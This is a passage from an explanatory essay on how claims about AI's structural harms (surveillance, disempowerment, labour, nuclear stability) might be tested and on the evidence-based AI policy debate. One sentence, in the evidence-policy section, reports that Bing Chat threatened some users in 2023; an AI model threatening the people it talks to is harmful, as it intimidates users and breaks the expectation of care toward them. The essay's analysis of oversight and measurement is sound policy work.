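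Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This also suggests that the forces were using the software, since a purchase made for show would not explain these changes.

The study also has the kind of staggered design described above, because facial-recognition companies won their first police contract from a recently restive prefecture at different times. Before winning one, they produced software at about the same pace as other companies. Two years afterwards they had produced about 49 percent more, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

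The study has several limits:

- The weather is random, but which prefectures own AI isn't. An unmeasured difference between them, such as tougher policing in general, could explain part of the result.
- The data cover unrest that journalists reported. Surveillance might reduce the reporting as well as the protests, although the economists found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia.
- The comparison is between prefectures in the same quarter, so anything that affects the whole country at once drops out.

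The last limit matters most for claims about regimes. Beraja said in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the evidence "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". But Beraja and colleagues caution in their paper that their findings do not mean China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least not "yet". AI could reduce local protests without making the government more secure, for example if the same grievances surfaced in another way.

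Even with these limits, it is a stronger test than any available for deterrence. Beraja and colleagues had hundreds of places, dated purchases and a recurring outside shock, while a researcher studying deterrence has only nine nuclear-armed states, whose purchase dates are mostly secret.

### The attributable fraction

Climate scientists also have to explain single events, since nobody can rerun a hot summer without the greenhouse gases. Asking whether warming "caused" a heatwave leads nowhere, because heatwaves also happened before industry. Scientists ask instead how much warming changed the probability, and express the answer as the attributable fraction:

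attributable fraction = 1 − p0/p1

Here p1 is the probability of such an event in the world as it is, and p0 is its probability without the suspected cause. Suppose the yearly chance of a great-power war is 1 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it. The fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.015, or one third. Over a very long run, a third of the wars in the world with AI would be additional ones. This doesn't mean that AI contributes a third of the causes of each war, or that a historian could pick out the additional ones.

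The formula is closely related to the Bayesian one because the ratio p1/p0, here 1.5, is also the likelihood ratio that a war would provide for the claim that AI has raised the risk this much. A fraction of one half means the risk has doubled.

The fraction measures only the net change, though. Stupples thought that transparent oceans might either increase or reduce stability, and AI could do both at once. If it prevented half of the wars that would otherwise have happened, lowering the risk to 0.5 percent a year, but also caused new ones at a rate of 1 percent a year, the total risk would be 1.5 percent. The formula would still give one third, but AI would be responsible for two-thirds of the wars that occurred.

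For AI, the difficulty is estimating p0, the probability that an event would have happened without it. Climate scientists can estimate p0 because they have models built on physics. They run a model many times with pre-industrial levels of greenhouse gases, count how often the temperature passes a threshold, and check the model against more than a century of measurements. No equations describe how governments decide to go to war, and there have been too few great-power wars to check a model against.

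It also isn't obvious what a world without AI would look like. It could be one where nobody invented machine learning, or one where progress stopped in 2019. Either way, a navy that couldn't buy AI would have spent the money on something else, perhaps more sonar or satellites. Greenhouse gases are simpler to remove from a model, because modelers can set a lower concentration as a definite number.

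Small disagreements about p0 change the answer a great deal. In the table, the yearly chance of war with AI is always 1.5 percent.

| Yearly chance of war without AI (p0) | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1.0% | 33% |
| 1.4% | 7% |
| 2.0% | −33% |

A negative fraction means AI has made war rarer. People who disagree about whether war became less likely after 1945 could defend any of these rows, and p1 is just as uncertain.

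The method is more promising where events are frequent and researchers can run the comparison without AI themselves. If teams of security testers break into 20 of 100 practice networks in a week without AI and 50 with it, the fraction attributable to AI is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60 percent. This result applies only to those testers and networks, but a critic can repeat the exercise.

### Indicators of lost influence

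For slow changes, a published indicator can partly substitute for an experiment. Raymond D, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, listed the unsolved problems with such indicators in a follow-up post in May 2025. They include which features of the world to track, how to measure and forecast them, and how to allow for important things that are hard to measure. He called this work the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was making no effort to do it. Governments are an awkward audience for such indicators because some may benefit from a loss of human influence.

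A slow decline in measured human influence will look like confirmation to anyone who expected a decline. It tests their prediction only if someone wrote down beforehand how far influence should fall by a certain year.

*Memetic Capture* (2026), a proposal for governing AI's effects on culture, is unusually specific about what to measure. It combines four scores:

- Production, which falls as AI makes more of a society's cultural output.
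- Selection, the share of decisions about what audiences see that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach.
- Participation, which compares the time people spend interacting with each other and with AI.
- Diversity, which compares the variety of AI-generated culture with that of the society's human-made culture.

The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly things are spread across categories. For shares p, it is the sum of −p × log2(p). If human writers in a country publish equally in four languages, the entropy is 2 bits. If AI produces 70 percent of its text in one of those languages and 10 percent in each of the others, the entropy is about 1.36 bits. The score is 1 when AI's output is at least as varied as the human baseline, and falls towards 0 as AI's output becomes more uniform. The simplest formula with those properties gives 1.36/2,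 or 0.68. However, if human writers begin to imitate AI, both entropies fall and the score can stay high.

The selection score has a different weakness. It counts oversight as meaningful if a person has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so at more than a minimum rate. A very good algorithm would rarely need overruling, so an improvement could be mistaken for a loss of human control. An editor could also meet the minimum by reversing a few trivial choices each week. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Raymond D raised the same worry about disempowerment indicators in general.

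*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, raises a more basic objection to many of these proposals. AI adoption figures do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who have AI write all their code may be building things they could never have built alone, or they may no longer understand their own products, and the share of code written by AI would be the same in both cases. Business surveys and Claude usage data have this problem too, since a delegated task may be a chore or a decision.

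The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and people's own reports of how much control they have. It also suggests checking whether people can still predict what a system will do, since having more options gives them little power if they can't tell what each one does.

Its most testable suggestion is to check whether human overseers are only rubber-stamping. A tester sends them cases they should reject and counts how many they approve. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend decisions, and inspectors slip in 50 wrong recommendations a month. If reviewers catch 45 a month in 2027 but only 10 a month in 2032, human oversight there has become a formality. If they still catch 45 while AI handles ten times as many cases, that is evidence against a loss of control in that office.

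One commenter pointed out that planted cases would mainly cover the mistakes testers expect. An office may also notice a real error and fail to act because it fears liability or is slow. Inspectors could partly address this by recording how long each office takes to correct the errors its reviewers find.

The most usable public series at present is a set of AI Economic Indicators from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which lets anyone follow the employment patterns in their payroll study as new data arrive. The indicators don't include predictions, so a forecaster has to specify the size of the expected change, the date and the result that would count as failure. Because the headline measure changed between versions of the study, a careful forecaster would also specify which version counts and what happens if the researchers revise it. Even a correct forecast would not show that AI caused the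 employment gap, because someone who blames remote work might have forecast the same gap.

### A dated forecast from 272 experts

Some forecasts come with numbers and a date. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their own field, the experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

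The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. In a second scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance, and five stayed above 10 percent. The table lists four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
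|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization and competitive dynamics are close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure, so the probabilities given for them are among the few dated ones for structural harm. But they will be hard to score in 2030, mainly because of what "catastrophic" includes.

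An outcome is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a civilisational scale. The scale describes this level as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" for democracy and "Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" for privacy. These phrases give experts a rough idea of how bad an outcome to imagine, but no criteria that a judge in 2030 could use to recognise one. "Lock-in" is especially hard to judge because it means that a regime will last. A dictatorship that will endure for centuries could look the same in 2030 as one that will collapse in 2040.

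The intangible clause also makes the rest of the forecast harder to score. Each expert gave a single probability covering ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy, so the 18 percent for power centralization may mostly reflect lost money or lost democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different harms, and that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The published averages can't be split into separate probabilities for deaths or money.

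Even the financial threshold needs work. If AI cost 400,000 workers $50,000 a year each for five years, the loss would be $100 billion, which is serious but hardly comparable to a million deaths. The scale doesn't specify whether losses can build up over the five years or must come from one event. A $50 billion loss fits no level on the scale, because the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold after pilot tests because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

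Judges would also have to decide which scenario came true. The higher probabilities assume that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, so a forecaster could cite any new safeguard to excuse a forecast that turned out too high. The study defines the alternative scenario only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

Suppose judges solve all of this, and by September 2030 none of the 24 risks has produced a catastrophe. How much that would count against the experts depends on whether the risks tend to occur together, which the survey didn't measure. The published probabilities add up to an expected total of at least 2.5 catastrophic risks out of 24. The chance of no catastrophe at all would be about 7 percent or less if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 78.5 percent if they nearly always occurred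 together.

A sceptic might give a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe in five years. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence would favour the sceptic over the panel by a likelihood ratio of at least 14 if the risks are independent, but the ratio could be as low as 1.3 if they occur together. The risks certainly overlap to some extent, since one AI-designed pathogen would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

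The experts may also be too pessimistic. Many panelists nominated themselves or were referred by colleagues, each rated only risks in their own field, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Other forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but they defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's.

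The next survey would be much easier to score if it asked separately about deaths, money and each intangible harm, and asked for the chance that none of the catastrophes happens. For democracy and privacy, it could also name a published index, a threshold and a panel of judges. The judges might still disagree, but the forecasters would know beforehand who would decide. Meanwhile, researchers could score the lower levels of harm. "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 deaths, so five years should bring enough cases to show whether the experts' probabilities are too high.

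### The 2019 predictions, restated

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's five predictions can be treated the same way. The table gives each one a quantity, a date and results that would count for or against it. The thresholds are proposals for people to debate before any data come in. Each comparison is meant to rule out the main rival cause. A result that falls between the last two columns would not count for or against the prediction.

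| Prediction | Quantity | Comparison | Main rival cause | Earliest useful date | Result for | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure nuclear forces | Share of dummy mobile launchers that analysts locate at the same moment | Same satellite images, analysts without AI | More and better satellites | 2030 | Under 50% without AI, at least 90% with it | AI adds less than 10 points |
| Cyber offence gains | Share of practice networks breached in a week | Same networks when neither side has AI | More systems online | 2027 | Breaches at least a quarter more common when both sides have AI | No more breaches, or fewer |
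| Monopoly | Four largest firms' share of an industry's sales | Late-adopting industries with similar earlier trends | Mergers, and growth that began before AI | 2032 | Share rises at least 5 points more in early-adopting industries | Difference under 1 point, or reversed |
| Labour displacement | Employment at all ages in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI | Less exposed occupations with similar remote-work scores | Remote work | 2030 | At least 10% behind since November 2022 | Less than 3% behind |
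| Privacy erosion | Share of volunteers whom testers identify from anonymous posts | Same posts, testers without AI | More personal data online | 2027 | At least twice as many identified | Less than a tenth more |

In the cyber row's test, either both sides have AI or neither does, because the prediction is that AI helps attackers more than defenders. An exercise in which only the attackers had AI would show that AI helps attackers, which few people doubt. Organisers should assign the teams at random, so that the more skilled testers don't all end up in one group.

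The labour row covers every age, as the 2019 prediction did. In the Stanford payroll sample, the most exposed fifth was about 2 percent behind the whole workforce by June 2026, so the gap would have to widen a lot for the prediction to hold. Because AI and remote work affect many of the same occupations, the margin of error will be wide, and a result near either threshold should count as undecided.

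The monopoly row covers industries that use AI, such as insurance or retail, so the market for AI models needs a separate test. The privacy row covers only privacy from strangers. Privacy from governments would need a different measure, such as the share of city residents whom the police can track by face.

The tests in the nuclear, cyber and privacy rows cover only mechanism claims. The 90 percent threshold for launchers is the easiest proposal to dispute, because it assumes that a state worries only when nearly all of its weapons are exposed. A government with few launchers might panic at 50 percent, or at a rumour. To test the risk claim, researchers would have to ask military planners beforehand what level of exposure would make them change their alert status, and few would answer in public.

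## Deciding before the evidence is in

The tests proposed for the 2019 predictions would give their first useful results between 2027 and 2032, but governments are writing rules for AI now. If they wait for proof, the harm may be very hard to undo by the time anyone can prove it. And if people act on a warning in time, the warning looks mistaken because the harm doesn't happen.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

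In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. They were still debating its cause in September 1987, when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the gases.

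The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Someone who knew only these figures could conclude that the chemists had exaggerated the danger.

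To answer that, researchers need to know what would have happened without the treaty. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated the gases and production grew by 3 percent a year. This "world avoided" lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the summer radiation that burns skin had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

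In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere, a layer well above the weather, stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. An observer who measured only that layer would have had decades of reassuring data before the collapse.

The simulation is persuasive because researchers had already tested its chemistry in laboratories and in the atmosphere. But *It's official*, an online review of the study, notes that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, would have affected sea temperatures. The 3 percent growth rate is also an assumption about business, and companies might have switched to other gases for their own reasons.

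Predictions about AI would have to rely mostly on that kind of assumption about human behaviour. Nobody has a tested model of how frightened governments behave. Economists could simulate a labour market without some safeguard, but the result would depend on guesses about how fast firms adopt AI and how many new jobs appear. The closest substitute may be to compare early and late adopters again, but of a rule rather than a technology.

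A quiet period after a safeguard is adopted provides almost no evidence about how large the original risk was, because no one can observe what would have happened without the safeguard. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some harm within ten years at 60 percent if nobody acts, and another puts it at 5 percent. If nobody acts and ten years pass without the harm, someone who began with 50 percent confidence in each forecaster should now have only 30 percent confidence in the first. Now suppose a government acts and removes nine-tenths of the risk. Ten quiet years are then 94 percent likely on the first forecast and 99.5 percent likely on the second, so confidence in the first forecaster falls only to 49 percent.

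Forecasters can excuse a failed prediction by crediting a safeguard with preventing the harm. The ozone forecast has better support, because the concentration of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has slowly declined since. A heeded warning about AI should leave similar evidence. For example, a warning about AI and nuclear weapons can have kept the peace only if at least one government changed its plans or equipment in response.

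### Harm that becomes clear too late

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new and easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the lack of early knowledge to new technologies still changing, and to their effects showing only once people have deployed them widely and built them into economic and social life.

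Structural harms fit this description. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to interests that the whole of society shares, such as the rule of law. She argues that societal harm usually appears later than the others, and often arises because many organisations use a system repeatedly and none feels responsible.

Courts are poorly placed to notice such harm because they wait for somebody to complain. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, or may be unable to show that it caused their loss. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem. Even people who know may find the loss too small to justify a legal challenge, which she calls the threshold problem. If companies used AI to charge ten million customers an extra $20 a year, the total would be $200 million a year, but few people would go to court over $20. Lund, in *Collective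 Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU rules similarly overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

A harm that appears late looks the same at first as one that never comes. Smuha's account therefore shows that the absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety, but not that any particular harm is on its way.

Collingridge's remedies don't require anyone to predict the harm. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open and managing entrenchment, a society's growing dependence on a technology. A system made of many small units leaves more choices than one that relies on a few large ones. A benefits office that introduces AI could keep enough trained staff to decide cases without it. This would cost money every year, and the money would look wasted if the AI worked well.

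### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that are "ineffective or even harmful", while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In their 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues had warned only that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary", so the 2026 wording gives more weight to the risk of acting too soon. In the 2026 edition they also warn that ineffective measures can become entrenched, which means Collingridge's problem applies to laws as well as technologies.

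In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry more about waiting for evidence. They argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have no precedent, and that companies shape much of the evidence. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

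They also cite past arguments against acting on uncertain evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

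These cases show how an industry can use calls for evidence to delay regulation, but they are weaker support for acting before evidence exists. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence. Casper and colleagues' example of the space shuttle Challenger is similar. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but engineers had safety warnings and neglected them. The ozone treaty is closer to the situation with AI, because governments agreed to it before scientists had settled the cause of the damage.

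On the other side, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, argues that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues, who quote the article, complain that five of the seventeen had industry ties it did not disclose, though a later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations. They also quote the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate them. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to wait until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. For structural predictions, that would require knowing what would have happened with existing systems alone.

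In September 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and asked a group of experts for a better approach. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as evidence, as well as observed harm. It points out that we can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and no equally reliable theory predicts how a labour market or a military rivalry will respond to AI.

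Bommasani and colleagues also favour policies that generate evidence, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. Casper and colleagues recommend similar policies. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

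The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They mostly disagree about how much evidence should come before a ban or a limit, and how far to trust the people asking for more evidence.

### A simple rule, worked with numbers

A common rule for deciding under uncertainty is to act if

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the harm happens if nobody acts, L is the avoidable loss (the part of the harm that the measure would prevent), and C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits lost by taking it.

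Suppose a government fears that AI will close off entry-level office careers, at a cost of $200 billion in lost income. Hiring subsidies would cost $2 billion and prevent a quarter of the loss, or $50 billion. If the chance of the loss is 10 percent, the expected benefit is $5 billion, which is more than the subsidies cost. The break-even probability is the cost of the subsidies divided by the loss they would prevent, or 4 percent. The government can therefore justify the subsidies without proof, as long as it has good reason to think the chance is above 4 percent.

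By the same formula, requiring 95 percent confidence would make sense only if the subsidies cost $47.5 billion, almost as much as the loss they would prevent.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose that monitoring for three years costs $0.1 billion and shows for certain whether the harm is coming. By then, firms will have dismantled their training schemes, so the subsidies will cost $6 billion and prevent only $30 billion of the loss. The table gives the expected gain over doing nothing, in billions of dollars.

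| Chance of harm (p) | Act now: 50p − 2 | Monitor, then decide: 24p − 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 6% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.3 |

At 6 percent the simple rule favours the subsidies, but monitoring first is better until the probability exceeds about 7 percent. If the subsidies would be just as cheap and effective in three years, monitoring first would be better for any probability up to 95 percent. The case for acting early therefore depends heavily on how fast control becomes harder. Researchers can study that rate directly, for example by tracking how many firms have closed their training schemes, and it may be easier to agree on than p.

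Monitoring is valuable only because it produces evidence in time to inform a decision. If nobody collects that evidence, a government that waits three years knows no more than before. Predictions about deterrence are harder to test. Counting wars would take centuries to show whether the yearly risk of war had doubled, so waiting for the evidence can amount to deciding never to act.

### Where the rule breaks

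Comparing a policy's expected benefit with its cost fails as a decision rule when the possible loss is enormous and its probability can't be tested. Suppose somebody values the damage from a nuclear war at $1,000 trillion and proposes a limit on military AI that would cost $2 billion and prevent a tenth of that damage. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the chance of an AI-caused war is above 1 in 50,000. An advocate who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 gets an expected benefit of $10 billion, but at 1 in 100,000 it would be only $1 billion. No available evidence could show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the decision depends on whose estimate is used.

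A critic can use the rule just as easily to reject the limit, with no more evidence for her number than the advocate has for his. If she thinks there is a 1 in 50,000 chance that holding back one side's AI would lead to such a war, the limit has an expected cost of $20 billion.

As a precaution, advocates can first state the break-even probability, then ask whether any evidence could show that the true probability is above or below it. For the hiring subsidies, people can at least use the record of earlier technologies to argue about whether the probability is above 4 percent. For the limit on military AI, the calculation adds very little to the judgement that went into it. Governments may still adopt the limit, but they should defend it on other grounds, such as that it is cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if the fear is mistaken.

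### What each side gets right

People who want a high standard of evidence have good reason to worry that a low one would justify wasteful measures. Suppose advocates propose fifty measures like the subsidies, and they put the chance of each harm at 5 percent when it is really 1 percent. Every measure passes the test, but together they cost $100 billion and bring an expected benefit of $25 billion. Advocates also tend to notice the harms they already worry about, and nobody checks their estimates afterwards if each harm that fails to appear counts as a success. Rules can also have structural effects. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, so a rule meant to make AI safer could make the AI market more monopolistic.

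People who want a low standard of evidence are right that a high one isn't neutral. A government that does nothing has still made a choice, and people outside the AI industry may suffer much of the resulting harm. Evidence of structural harms would also seldom meet a high standard in time, because these harms tend to be rare or slow and to have several causes. If no claim about deterrence could ever meet the standard, the government would make the same decision whether AI is dangerous or harmless.

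It seems most reasonable to require stronger evidence for measures that cost more or are harder to reverse. The 2024 article's phrase "highly committal" suggests this, since it leaves room for inexpensive, reversible measures on weaker evidence. The formula gives the same result, because a lower C means a lower break-even probability. In the subsidy example, monitoring is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.4 percent.

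### Measures that either side can defend

Measures that mainly produce evidence are the easiest to defend. A sceptic can support them because they might show that a fear is unfounded, and someone who expects harm can support them because they might reveal it before it is entrenched. But most current proposals concern the developers of AI models, while structural harm may come from thousands of companies that use those models as intended. A system for reporting incidents could miss such harm completely, because there may be no incident to report. The measures would need to cover users as well:

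- Monitoring: Smuha proposes a public body modelled on the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information about the environment. She admits that democracy or the rule of law is harder to measure than pollution, but existing indices already break the rule of law into parts. Such a body could also keep its survey questions unchanged for long enough to show a trend.
- Reporting duties: Large employers could report when they start using AI and for which tasks. Researchers could then compare early and late adopters without relying on scores for whole occupations.
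- Data access: Vetted researchers could link AI companies' usage records to payroll records without learning any worker's name. Smuha also proposes a right for anyone to see information about the AI systems that public authorities use.

None of these would reveal much about nuclear forces, since no regulator can require a navy to report. Rival states would have to agree to exchange data, as the United States and Russia did for launchers under New START until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

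Casper and colleagues see practically no downside in requiring developers to register large models, because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is probably true of a register of models, but records of which firms use AI, and for what, are more sensitive. Competitors would like to see them, and carelessly linking them to payroll data could erode workers' privacy, one of the harms the measures are supposed to detect. Exempting small firms would reduce the burden, and an expiry date would force legislators to check whether anyone had used the data.

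Monitoring can also become a way to put off a decision, which is what Casper and colleagues fear about calls for more research. Governments could guard against this by publishing in advance what they would do in response to each result. For example, the hiring subsidies would begin if employment in the most exposed jobs were at least 10 percent behind that in comparable jobs in 2030, and the reporting duty would end if the gap were under 3 percent.

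Duties to document risks may also change the risks being documented. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. They expect that companies required to document risks for outsiders would manage those risks more carefully. Later records would then show fewer problems, which a sceptic could take as proof that the duty was never needed. To tell whether the duty worked or was unnecessary, someone has to start collecting data before it takes effect.
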